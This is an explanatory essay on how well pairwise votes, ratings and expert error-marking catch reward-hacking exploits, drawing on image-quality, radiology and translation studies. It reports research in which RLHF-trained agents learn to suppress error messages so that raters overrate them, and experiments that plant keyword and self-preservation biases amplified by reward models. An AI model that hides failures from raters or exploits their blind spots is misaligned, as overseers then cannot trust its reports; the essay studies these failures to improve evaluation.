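That sounds poor, but it compares well with the preference vote. A model with no invented citations would get about 50 flags per 1,000 answers, and telling 50 from 68 takes about 2,800 judgments per group, a ninth of what the votes required. If the developer knows H and F, perhaps from answers with planted faults, a simple correction recovers the true prevalence:

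(share flagged − F) / (H − F) = (0.0675 − 0.05) / (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.05

The flags also identify particular answers, which a win rate does not. An expert can look up the citations in the 68 flagged answers much faster than in all 1,000, and will find 20 real examples.

Developers can improve detection by having several raters read each answer, but the result depends heavily on how they combine the raters' flags. The figures below assume that raters err independently.

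| Rule for flagging an answer | Exploits caught, of 50 | Wrong flags, of 950 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 20 | 48 | 30% |
| Majority of three | 18 | 7 | 72% |
| Any of three | 39 | 135 | 22% |
| Majority of 15 | 11 | 0 | about 100% |
| At least three of 15 | 49 | 34 | 59% |

A majority vote of three raters catches 35% of the exploits, fewer than one rater working alone, and a majority vote of 15 catches only 21%, because most people don't report these exploits. Flagging an answer when any of three raters reports an exploit catches 78%, but wrongly flags about one clean answer in seven.

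*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) explains when each kind of rule works. As a group grows, the share of its members who raise a flag settles close to H when there is a fault and close to F when there isn't. A threshold between the two will separate the cases almost perfectly if the group is large enough. In the example, the threshold must lie between 5% and 40%, so a majority rule fails and a threshold of three out of 15 (20%) does very well.

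Radiologists face the same problem. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) combined independent readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists. On average, a radiologist caught 76% of the cancers and gave false alarms on 34% of the other cases. Because the first rate is above 50% and the second is below it, a majority vote improved both. With an adjusted vote threshold, groups of five could catch 86% of cancers at about the same false alarm rate as one radiologist. For spinal X-rays, *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found that majority votes among three or five readers reduced false alarms but did not significantly increase the share of abnormalities detected. Majority votes among seven or nine readers improved both.

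All of these gains depend on raters missing different things. Suppose 70% of raters catch the clumsy half of the invented citations, but only 10% catch the skilful half. The average rater still catches 40% of them, but the share caught by at least one of three raters falls from 78% to 62%.

### Faults that both outputs share

In the example, the original model never invents citations. Suppose the developer instead compares the new assistant with another trained version that invents them just as often, but in different answers. The new assistant still wins 60% of clean comparisons. Raters now sometimes reject the other version for its invented citations too, so the new assistant's overall win rate is 59.6%, almost the same as the 60% it would be if neither model invented citations.

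A vote between the two six-fingered violinists contains no information about fingers because both have the same flaw. Thurstone's model uses only the difference S₁ − S₂, so a penalty that applies equally to both items drops out. Bradley-Terry uses only the ratio of π₁ to π₂, so halving both changes nothing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that even a complete set of choice probabilities, which would require infinitely many votes, determines the outputs' values only up to a constant.

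This cancellation is also one of the main strengths of comparisons. Thurstone observed that someone in a generous mood will see more merit in both specimens. The two impressions then rise together, so r is positive and the difference between them varies less at random. If one specimen is better by half of σ, it wins 64% of votes when r is zero and 69% when r is 0.5. Comparison removes whatever the two judgments have in common, including the effect of an exploit in both outputs.

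### Raters who see only part of what happened

So far raters have had some chance of noticing the exploit. If the evidence lies outside what they can see, they have none, and the new assistant keeps its full 60%.

Lang and colleagues modelled what training does when a rater sees only part of what a system did. The rater sees an observation, such as a log, and forms a belief about the system's behaviour. The rater then chooses between two observations according to how valuable the behaviour behind each one probably was, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it rewards behaviour that looks good given the rater's beliefs.

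The main example is an agent installing a graphics driver and a toolkit called CUDA. The agent can add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped that step or tried, failed and hid the error. A trusting rater assumes the agent probably skipped it, which is less bad than a hidden failure. Training on this rater's choices teaches the agent to hide its errors.

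In a second example, the agent installs the NumPy package, and a successful installation normally produces no message. The agent could print a long log to prove that the installation worked, but raters dislike long logs. If raters are too suspicious when no message appears, the agent learns to print the log anyway. Telling raters to be more sceptical can therefore replace one distortion with another.

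Lang and colleagues prove that one or both of these failures must occur whenever training on such feedback prefers the wrong behaviour, as long as each course of events always produces the same observation. The argument is short. Call a system's true average value J, and the average value that raters attribute to it J_obs. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which raters overestimate it, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

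J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

The system that training prefers has a higher J_obs (human approval) and a lower J (the goal) than the system that is really best, so its J_obs − J is larger. This means that E⁺ has risen, E⁻ has fallen, or both. Lang and colleagues call a rise in E⁺ "deceptive inflation", because the system looks better than it is, and a fall in E⁻ "overjustification", because the system has sacrificed real value to correct an unfairly low impression.

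Lang and colleagues show that a researcher who knows the raters' beliefs exactly and has unlimited votes can sometimes, but not always, correct for what the raters can't see. In the NumPy example, the votes determine the value of every outcome up to a constant. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. Raters therefore can't judge the two outcomes separately, and their votes determine only an average of the two values. In small simulations, correcting for beliefs produced the best behaviour in three cases out of four, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck.

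These results assume a perfectly rational rater. Lang and colleagues call this assumption false but optimistic, meaning that they expect real raters to do at least as badly. As an exception, a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how often the agent hid errors would judge it correctly on average without seeing any single case. No real rater has that knowledge, but the exception suggests that telling raters how a system tends to behave might help even when they can't see what it did.

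### Votes that record a choice without a reason

Raters can see everything, judge correctly, and still teach a system something nobody wants. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) demonstrated this with a language model trained to give one of two kinds of answer when a request contained the words "can you". One kind was helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI" for no good reason. The other was poor or harmful and left the word out.

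GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 requests, and the best and worst answers to each request became a pair. Only the winner mentioned AI in 41% of pairs, and only the loser did in 0.12%. But when Hahm and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 pairs with similar content, it preferred the version without "AI" 79% of the time. The gap arose because GPT-4.1 was choosing better answers, which happened to contain the word, and not because it favored the word itself.

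Twenty human participants did much the same when they picked the best and worst answers to 1,000 requests, with figures of 36% and 1.3% respectively. The answers they preferred were in fact more helpful, but a preference for good answers and a preference for answers about AI explain these votes equally well.

A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's votes learned some of both. It scored the version with "AI" higher in 77% of pairs with otherwise similar content. When Hahm and colleagues trained the language model against this reward, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100%. The language model's win rate against its original version also rose, so a developer watching only the win rate would have seen steady improvement.

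A weaker link between quality and the keyword than the original, extreme one also had an effect. When answers with the keyword were only slightly better, picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised the keyword's frequency from 11% to 33%. The frequency didn't rise when answers with and without the keyword were about equally good. In another experiment, the effect appeared even when only 5% of the preference data contained the pattern. Nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a wish for self-preservation, also grew when Hahm and colleagues selected high-scoring answers. However, they built the link into the model on purpose, and they say it is an open question whether it arises in normal training.

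Showing people pairs that differ only in the suspect feature would distinguish between the two explanations, as it did for GPT-4.1, but someone has to suspect the feature first.

### Where real raters depart from the theory

The worked example assumes that raters who notice an invented citation always reject the answer, but many might not. If half of those who noticed ignored it and voted on the prose, the win rate would be 59.4%, and distinguishing that from 60% would take about 105,000 votes per group.

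It also assumes that an unnoticed exploit has no effect on the vote, which is generous to the raters. Invented evidence can be persuasive, as in Wen and colleagues' open-access example. Suppose an answer with an invented citation wins every comparison in which the rater doesn't notice. The overall win rate becomes

(0.95 × 0.60) + (0.05 × 0.60 × 1) = 0.60

which is exactly the figure for a model with no exploits. The votes gained from the 60% of raters who are fooled make up for those lost to the 40% who aren't. If fewer than 40% noticed, the exploit would raise the win rate.

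Some votes have little to do with either answer. If raters pick the left-hand answer whatever it says in one vote out of ten, random ordering keeps this from favouring either model, but these votes still pull all win rates towards 50%. Win rates of 60% and 58.8% become 59% and 57.9%, and the number of votes needed rises from 26,000 to about 33,000. Earlier items can also affect judgments. *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* discusses several such biases in forced choices, where the simple theory would predict none.

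Many studies let raters declare a tie, as Arena does. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated this, counting each tie as half a vote for each side. The scores varied less between simulated experiments, but they consistently understated the real differences between the options, because the simulated raters declared a tie when the difference was small. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise against offering ties unless the analysis models them explicitly.

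The calculations for direct questions assume that the 40% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate are constant, but a rater's criterion can shift during a session. Someone who has read 50 clean answers in a row may start to expect them and want stronger evidence before flagging an answer. The hit rate measured in a test where half the items are faulty may therefore not hold when only one in 20 is.

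## Experiments comparing pairwise choices with absolute ratings

Image-quality researchers have run some of the clearest tests of whether people judge better by comparing two things or by scoring them one at a time. They can damage a photograph by a controlled amount, then count how many judgments it takes to detect the damage.

### Four methods on the same ten photographs

Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk (2012), in *Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment*, compressed each of ten photographs at three strengths. They also sharpened each one at three strengths, with a filter that can improve a picture in small doses and spoils it in large ones. They then tried four ways of collecting opinions:

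- Single stimulus: the viewer sees one picture for three seconds and rates it from bad to excellent.
- Double stimulus: the viewer sees the original and an altered version for three seconds each, in random order, and rates both.
- Forced choice: the viewer sees two versions side by side for as long as they like and must pick the better one.
- Similarity judgement: the viewer picks the better one and also marks on a sliding scale how much better it is.

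Seventeen people did the rating tasks and 11 did the comparisons, each three times on different days. All four methods put the versions in almost the same order, so they differed mainly in how much data they needed. Mantiuk and colleagues measured this by effect size, the gap between two versions' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Forced choice had the largest effect sizes, significantly larger than those of either rating method. Similarity judgement was in between and did not differ significantly from any of the others. Showing viewers the original before they rated a picture made no significant difference, perhaps because they then had two pictures to rate instead of one.

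The table gives the number of judgments needed for an 80% chance of showing that two compression levels differ in quality.

| Comparison | Single stimulus | Double stimulus | Forced choice | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median photograph, larger difference | 38 | 27 | 26 | 26 |
| Median photograph, smaller difference | 66 | 36 | 29 | 48 |
| Photograph of a woman | 276 | 161 | 30 | 111 |
| Photograph of sailing | 2,115 | 381 | 2,736 | 1,271 |

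Forced choice needed far fewer judgments than ratings on the photograph of a woman, 30 instead of 276. On the sailing photograph, people probably could hardly see the difference with any method. Forced choice appears to have done worse than the other methods there, but those figures are extrapolated from tiny effects in 33 or 51 judgments.

Forced choice was also faster, with four in five viewers able to complete 123 rounds of comparing three versions of a photograph in half an hour, compared with 52 rounds of rating them one at a time. This is partly because the rating methods showed each picture for a fixed three seconds. Mantiuk and colleagues warn that single ratings may become more efficient when the differences between pictures are larger.

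None of these methods can establish whether sharpening improved the photographs. One viewer rated some moderately sharpened versions above the originals, while another rated most of them well below. The average ratings were also below those of the originals. A more sensitive method would only measure both opinions more precisely.

### Why pairs do better on small differences

Suppose a viewer's impressions of two pictures correspond to 3.9 and 4.2 on a five-point scale. The viewer gives both a 4 when rating them separately in whole numbers, so the ratings don't show the difference. But the viewer will probably pick the second picture when asked which is better.

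Men and colleagues describe other weaknesses of rating scales. People disagree about what "good" means, so a study needs many ratings to average out the differences. A viewer who gives one picture the top grade can't grade a later, better picture any higher. The steps between grades may also be unequal, so that going from "bad" to "poor" is a bigger change than going from "good" to "excellent". Pairwise choices avoid these problems because the viewer only has to say which of two pictures is better.

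Pairwise comparisons measure large differences poorly. If 18 of 20 viewers prefer one picture, the estimated gap is 1.9 just-noticeable differences (JNDs). If 19 do, it is 2.4, and if all 20 do, it is infinite. Analysts avoid the infinity by adding half a vote to each side, but the estimate still depends heavily on one or two people. In Men and colleagues' simulations, the error in the estimated gap was fairly stable up to two or three JNDs and then grew steadily. A rating scale can at least distinguish a somewhat worse picture from a terrible one.

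### Choosing which pairs to show

The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of items. A viewer needs 61 trials to rate 60 pictures and their original, but 1,770 (60 × 59 ÷ 2) to compare each of the 60 pictures with every other.

Mantiuk and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons with a sorting algorithm, which uses each answer to select the next pair. If a viewer prefers A to B and B to C, the algorithm ranks A above C without showing that pair. Sorting 60 pictures this way takes roughly 350 comparisons, most of them between pictures of similar quality, where extra votes are most useful.

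Using a sorting algorithm to reduce the number of comparisons makes exploits harder to detect, because it skips the comparisons that would reveal circular preferences (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). As the previous section explained, such circles are a sign that something besides overall quality is affecting the votes. Mantiuk and colleagues say they are quite common when viewers compare every pair, especially if the pictures are similar.

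Later methods start from ratings and use comparisons to refine them. In *Strategy for Boosting Pair Comparison and Improving Quality Assessment Accuracy*, Ling, Li and colleagues (2020) first turn each person's ratings into imaginary votes. If someone rated A above B, that counts as a vote for A, and equal ratings count as half a vote each. A version of Thurstone's model then estimates the quality of every item and how much opinions about it vary. The software uses these estimates to choose the real comparisons that would add the most information, researchers show people those pairs, and the cycle repeats. Ling and colleagues report that this is as accurate as full pair comparison and takes about as much effort as rating.

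The added information is about the ranking. Suppose viewers clearly prefer one image generator to another, but 5% of its pictures contain garbled lettering. Once the ranking is settled, the software stops requesting comparisons between the two, so viewers don't examine the lettering any further. A simple test of a model before and after training involves only two systems, so the important choice is which prompts to use. That is closer to the ITU's problem of finding "critical" scenes.

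### Making faint damage easier to see

Even direct comparison fails when the damage is faint enough. Men and colleagues therefore exaggerated the damage before showing it to people, a technique they call boosting.

Each question shows an original photograph and two damaged versions of it. In the plain form, the original appears between them. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk sees the pictures for five seconds and says which damaged version looks more like the original, or answers "not sure". Boosting changes the display in up to three ways.

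Amplification doubles each pixel's difference from the original. If v is a colour value in the original and w is the value in the damaged version, the new value is

v + 2 × (w − v)

so a pixel that went from 100 to 104 now goes to 108. Colour values have to stay between 0 and 255, and the software uses a smaller multiple where doubling would overshoot.

Zooming crops the picture to half its width and height, then enlarges the cropped part to full size. The test therefore leaves out any damage outside the crop.

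Flicker alternates each damaged version with the original in the same place, eight times a second, so that any difference between them seems to blink. The worker sees two flickering pictures and chooses the one that flickers more. Workers don't have to look back and forth and remember details, as they would in a spot-the-difference puzzle.

The main experiment used ten photographs and seven kinds of damage, including blur, noise and excessive sharpening, each at 12 strengths about a quarter of a JND apart. A "not sure" answer counted as half right. When workers compared the most faintly damaged images with undamaged copies, they scored 52% without boosting, barely better than guessing, and 88% with all three techniques combined. Across all comparisons, the scores were 77% and 86%, so boosting helps most with damage that people would otherwise miss.

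A second experiment used only motion blur, in steps of a tenth of a JND, and let a damaged picture take the middle position. In this experiment, 300 to 400 boosted answers measured the blur as precisely as 10,000 plain ones. Using a damaged picture in the middle works only if the pictures differ in a single way. A blurred picture and a discoloured one can be equally bad but look very different, so the differences between pictures don't add up along one scale.

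Men and colleagues report over 1.7 million responses, which matches the total workers submitted, including those the researchers rejected. The data released from the two experiments contain about 1.07 million triplet responses, still far more than in most studies of this kind.

In a third experiment, workers rated each picture beside its original, from 0 for imperceptible damage to 4 for very annoying damage. Some pictures were exact copies of the original, yet their average rating was above 1, the grade for perceptible but not annoying damage. Men and colleagues suspect that workers expected to find damage, because almost every other picture had some, and hesitated to say they couldn't see any. A comparison scale would not show this kind of false alarm, because it measures only the gaps between pictures and the analyst sets the original's score to zero.

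### From boosted pictures back to normal viewing

The JPEG committee, which develops image-compression standards, adopted boosted comparisons for AIC-3, its method for testing high-quality compression. Before the method became a standard, Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues tested a version of it in *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (2024). They compressed five pictures with five codecs at ten levels each and collected about 440,000 answers on Mechanical Turk.

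The boosted trials double the pixel differences, enlarge the images twofold and make them flicker, showing each for a tenth of a second at a time. These trials measure how visible the damage is after exaggeration, which differs from what people see when they look at a normal picture. AIC-3 therefore also includes plain trials, in which the worker says which of two compressed pictures is more degraded. Before answering, the worker must hold down a button at least once to switch between the compressed pictures and the original. The plain trials cover only every second compression level, so they need far fewer answers.

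Analysts calculate one set of scores from the boosted trials and another from the plain ones. They then fit a curve that converts the first set to the second:

plain score = a × (boosted score) + b × (boosted score)²

For example, if a is 0.4 and b is 0.05, a picture with a boosted score of 2 has a plain score of 0.8 + 0.2, or 1 JND. Testolina and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each combination of picture and codec, because boosting exaggerates some kinds of damage more than others. The boosted scores were about twice as large as the plain ones, and the converted scores were about twice as precise as scores from plain trials alone. Getting the same improvement from plain trials would normally take four times as many answers.

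"Normal viewing" is imprecise. Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression*, note that a JND threshold depends on the viewing conditions, and that researchers should state those conditions whenever they report a threshold.

Some researchers object to exaggerating damage at all. *In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images* (2025) rejects flicker because it could bias the assessment. It instead proposes showing the original and the compressed picture in the same place without flicker, and having viewers rate the damage from 0 to 100. The plain trials in AIC-3 partly address this objection, because the final scores refer to pictures without boosting.

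Careless workers were a bigger problem for Testolina and colleagues. Their test included easy questions comparing the original with its most heavily compressed version, and they kept a batch of answers only if the worker answered at least 70% of these correctly. That left 615 of 1,166 boosted batches and 260 of 494 plain ones, so they discarded almost half the work. They also included questions in which the two sides were identical. Before filtering, workers favoured the right-hand side on these questions, but the bias disappeared once the unreliable batches were removed.

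Workers can also answer "not sure", which the analysis counts as half a vote for each side. Testolina and colleagues included this option because *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods* (Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues, 2023) had shown that it reduces mental load. However, in Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk's simulations, counting ties as half-votes understated real differences.

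### Fidelity and appeal

The committee's method, AIC-3, became an international standard in February 2026. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — JPEG AIC Assessment of image coding* (2026) distinguishes fidelity, which is how closely a picture matches its source, from appeal, which is how pleasing it looks. AIC-3 measures fidelity. A picture with stronger colours may have more appeal than its source, but by definition no picture can have more fidelity than its source.

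The distinction matters for reward hacking because preference votes mostly measure appeal. If an AI system made a photograph more vivid than it should be, some viewers would vote for the more vivid version. Under AIC-3, the same viewers would judge only which version differs more from the original, so the added colour would count against the vivid version whether or not they liked it.

The method also covers faults that look natural. Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026), in *JPEG AIC2026*, warn that codecs based on neural networks can remove small structures or add plausible details that were not in the original. An invented leaf may look like any other until the picture alternates with the original, which makes the leaf appear and disappear. Researchers have applied AIC-3 to JPEG AI, one of these codecs, in an experiment with 96,200 responses from 459 people (*Subjective Visual Quality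 Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* (2025)).

### Comparing captions

Comparisons seem to be easier in other tasks too. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight people judge how well captions described pictures. The raters scored some captions directly, and in other trials chose between two captions for the same picture or between two pictures with their captions. On average, they were faster and agreed with one another more when choosing. Minni and colleagues also cite a study of paintings in which comparisons reduced the average time by 60%.

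They then trained one model to score captions using ratings and another using the same number of comparisons. The rank correlation with average human ratings was 0.81 for the first model's scores and 0.80 for the second's. Someone building a reward model would therefore lose very little by collecting comparisons instead of ratings, at least on this task.

However, faster and more consistent choices are not necessarily more accurate. Raters choosing between the captions "A dog on a beach" and "A dog races along the beach at sunset" may all quickly pick the livelier one, even if the photograph shows the beach at midday.

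### When ratings and choices disagree

The same person may give output A a higher score than output B, then prefer B when the two appear together. Much of this is likely to be noise. From Mantiuk and colleagues' median effect sizes, one can estimate that for two similar pictures, a single pair of ratings puts the better one ahead about 63% of the time, and a single forced choice picks it about 66% of the time. If the errors are independent, the two methods disagree on

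(0.63 × 0.34) + (0.37 × 0.66) = 0.46

or 46% of such pairs, even though neither method is biased. A handful of contradictions is therefore weak evidence that a model is exploiting one format or the other.

Ratings averaged over many people are more informative, because the noise largely cancels out. Suppose two research reports both contain an invented source. Raters who notice might give each report 2 out of 5 and still prefer the better written one. A developer who has only the pairwise votes might release the preferred report, unaware that the ratings show neither is acceptable.

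Ratings have a similar problem when the outputs are of different kinds. Mantiuk and colleagues note that people tend to use a separate scale for each scene, and even for each type of distortion. A 4 for a blurred picture may mean "good, considering the blur". Raters could likewise be lenient towards an answer written in a style that usually contains mistakes. Ratings can also shift when the other items shown change, as in the ITU's experiments with lightly and badly damaged pictures. Still, if a new model wins more votes while its average rating falls, it is worth reading its outputs closely for a fault that voters let better presentation outweigh.

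### Sensitivity and the detection of exploits

Forced choice picks up smaller differences than ratings do, so it should also catch subtler exploits when the exploit is the main visible difference between the two outputs. But training usually changes many things at once, so the exploit may not be the main difference.

Suppose an exploit makes a picture 1 JND worse in viewers' eyes, and they compare it with a clean version that is otherwise identical. The clean version gets 75% of the votes. A method that is twice as sensitive in effect stretches the gap to 2 JNDs, and the clean version then gets 91%. Now suppose that training has also made the exploited picture more attractive, by 1.5 JNDs. Overall it is ahead by half a JND, and greater sensitivity makes the result worse:

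| Sensitivity of the method | Votes for the clean picture, exploit only | Votes for the clean picture, exploit and extra polish |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 75% | 37% |
| Doubled | 91% | 25% |
| Quadrupled | 99.7% | 9% |

In the last column, the developer gets a clearer answer from the more sensitive method, and it is the wrong one.

AIC-3 asks viewers to judge fidelity to an original instead of appeal, which keeps polish from outweighing an exploit, but this works only if the original is trustworthy. Differences from the original appear as flicker, so viewers can see an exploit that both versions share if the original lacks it, but not if the original contains it too. Worse, if the original shows a violinist with six fingers and one version corrects the hand, the corrected hand will flicker and the method will record the improvement as damage.

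For a picture generated from a written prompt, the closest substitute for an original is a picture from the model before training. But two pictures of a violinist generated from the same prompt may differ in pose, lighting and background. If they alternated on screen, nearly every pixel would flicker, and a sixth finger would be hard to notice among the other differences.

Image editing is more promising because the user's own photograph is the reference. If a user asks a model to change the colour of a jacket, alternating the original and the edited picture would draw attention to an altered face or a missing button as well as to the jacket. The viewer would only have to decide which changes the user had asked for. Cropping could still hide a fault, since whoever chooses the crop has to guess where the faults are.

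Doubling a pixel difference has no direct equivalent in text. When a model revises a document, software can highlight every change, much as flicker does for pictures. The highlighting would show that a citation was added, but not whether the cited study exists.

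## Experiments on rater training, fatigue and rare faults

Checking whether a cited study exists takes knowledge and effort, and raters differ in both. Machine translation is a good field for measuring how much those differences matter, because a translation can read well and still be wrong, and someone fluent in both languages can usually point to the mistake.

### Professional translators and crowd raters

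WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, holds a contest in which people score competing systems. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators re-examine 20 sets of translations from the 2020 contest, ten from English to German and ten from Chinese to English. Human translators had produced three of the German sets and two of the English ones.

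The professionals read each sentence in the context of its document, highlighted up to five errors, and labelled each error by type and severity. A major error adds 5 points to the sentence's score, a minor one adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A sentence too garbled to analyse scores 25, and lower scores are better. For example, a sentence with one mistranslated phrase (major) and two slightly awkward ones (minor) scores 7. Each sentence's final score is the average from three raters.

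In both directions, the professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. WMT's raters, by contrast, had ranked one human Chinese-to-English translation last of the nine they scored, and one human English-to-German translation last of ten. The professionals ranked that German translation third. Linguists had written it by rewording an existing translation as heavily as they could, so it was accurate but far from literal. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate. If so, a system trained on crowd scores could gain reward by translating word for word.

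The contest's raters and the professionals differed in more than training. WMT's Chinese-to-English raters were crowd workers who compared each translation with a human one instead of the Chinese original, and its English-to-German raters were a mix of researchers and translators. Freitag and colleagues therefore ran a closer comparison, in which crowd workers and a separate group of professionals used the same scale, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect. In English to German, the crowd's averages ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, a spread four times as wide. In Chinese to English, the crowd ranked a machine system's translations first and one set of human translations seventh, while the professionals ranked both sets of human translations at the top.

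Each sentence had one crowd rating and three professional ones, so the crowd's ranking was noisier. But noise alone wouldn't bring the averages closer together, so the crowd probably overlooked or forgave mistakes. The professionals' simple scores ranked the systems in almost the same order as their colleagues' error marking, so the choice of raters seems to have mattered more than the choice of method. Marking errors is still more useful for finding exploits because it shows where they are.

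*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) also describes a project covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and made very few corrections when asked to edit them. In 2018, researchers used judgments from bilingual crowd workers to claim that a Chinese-to-English system had matched human translators. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) repeated the evaluation with professional translators and with bilingual people who had no training in translation. Freitag and colleagues summarize this research as showing that professionals could tell human from machine translations when crowd workers could not.

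Similar claims followed the 2019 contest. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) points out that crowd workers supplied about two thirds of the contest's judgments, and that fewer than half of those crowd judgments came from workers who had passed quality control.

Later evaluations have had to balance reliability against cost. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking takes about 950 error-marked sentences per system for English to German, and about 3,700 for Chinese to English. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) had professionals mark errors for its main results and give cheaper overall scores for its secondary ones. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues asked people to highlight errors and grade their severity, but not sort them into types, and then give an overall score.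 This was faster and cheaper than the full method, and about as reliable.

### Errors in confident prose

Unlike translators, who have the source text in front of them, people judging a chatbot's answer often have to look up the facts, and may not bother if the answer sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by giving language models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. Crowd workers then checked the answers for several types of error. They were told to use Wikipedia or Google to check facts, and their median pay was over £13 an hour. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves.

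| Style of answer | Answers with a factual error, according to the crowd | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while the crowd found the fewest in them. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong, which probably explains their lower true error rate. These figures exclude refusals.

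Individual raters may have done somewhat better than the table suggests. The crowd's label for each answer was the one most raters chose, so it missed any fault that fewer than half of them noticed. If the raters made independent mistakes and raised no false alarms, individuals who each caught 30% of the errors could have produced the 4.3% in the middle row. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could presumably recognize an assertive answer. Still, these problems would have to be very large to explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

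When raters notice one fault in an answer, they also tend to mark down its other qualities. Hosking and colleagues showed people some answers that belonged to a different question. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the question. Similarly, if an exploit makes a good first impression, raters may overrate the answer's other qualities.

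### Guidelines, tools and discussion

Telling people to be careful may not be enough when they check a confident answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of collecting pairwise judgments to train a reward model. In the first, annotators saw only the conversation and two responses. In the second, they also saw a guideline that a language model had written for that pair. In the third, they had the guideline plus search engines and AI assistants. The third method required a web search for factual questions. For code, annotators had an AI model run the program, but they made the final decision themselves.

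Adding the plain judgments to the existing training data raised the reward model's average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. Judgments made with guidelines raised it to 72.1, and those made with guidelines and tools raised it to 74.2. Each group of judgments covered different pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets before the experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points. The benefit of guidelines alone is therefore uncertain, but adding tools improved the score by clearly more than that margin.

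Liu and colleagues also measured how often different methods reproduced the labels in their human-verified data. A pair is "objective" if its answer is fairly uncontroversial.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

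This is weaker evidence that assistance improves accuracy, because the people who made the labels also used AI tools. If an assistant misled them, a similar assistant would repeat the mistake and be scored as correct. Still, the pattern makes sense, since assistance adds six points on objective questions, where raters can look things up, and only one on subjective questions.

Expertise is harder to test when nobody can look up the answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the labels given with "strong" confidence. The benchmark has 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time.

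Even with experienced judges, a discussion and a filter for confidence, almost a quarter of judgments would go the other way. Agreement on ordinary pairs is probably lower, because the filter tends to remove close calls. Discussion may also raise agreement for bad reasons, such as junior people deferring to senior ones. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the judges had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. In that time, judges could easily miss a broken control group in a proposal with an attractive idea.

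### The cost of naming a fault

Telling raters which faults to look for can help them, but it also changes how much they care about those faults and may make them less likely to notice others.

Hosking and colleagues had one group score the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. Another group checked the same answers against a list of errors before giving an overall score. The second group's scores followed almost every type of error more closely. The list also changed which model came first. Raters gave Falcon 40B an average of 3.79 and MPT 30B 3.76 without the list, compared with 3.66 and 3.77 with it. Falcon had misrepresented information from the request more than twice as often as MPT, which may be why its score was lower with the list. These gaps are small enough to be partly noise, but a developer could have judged either model better depending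 on whether raters used the list.

Ordinary users don't read a checklist before using a chatbot, so the scores from raters without the list are the better measure of human approval. The scores from raters with the list may be closer to the intended goal if it contains the right faults in the right proportions.

People who concentrate on errors can also overestimate them. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), participants reviewed a system that drew boxes around faces in photographs. Its accuracy stayed the same, but participants thought it was getting worse. Those who gave interactive feedback on its boxes perceived a steeper decline than those who gave only yes-or-no feedback. Raters who spend an hour looking for invented citations might likewise come to distrust genuine ones.

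The clearest evidence that people told to look for one thing can miss others comes from radiology. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. In the last scan, they had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists failed to notice it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. Training helped with the assigned task, as the radiologists found 55% of the nodules and people without medical training found 12%. But the 25 untrained people did no better at noticing the gorilla, which all of them missed.

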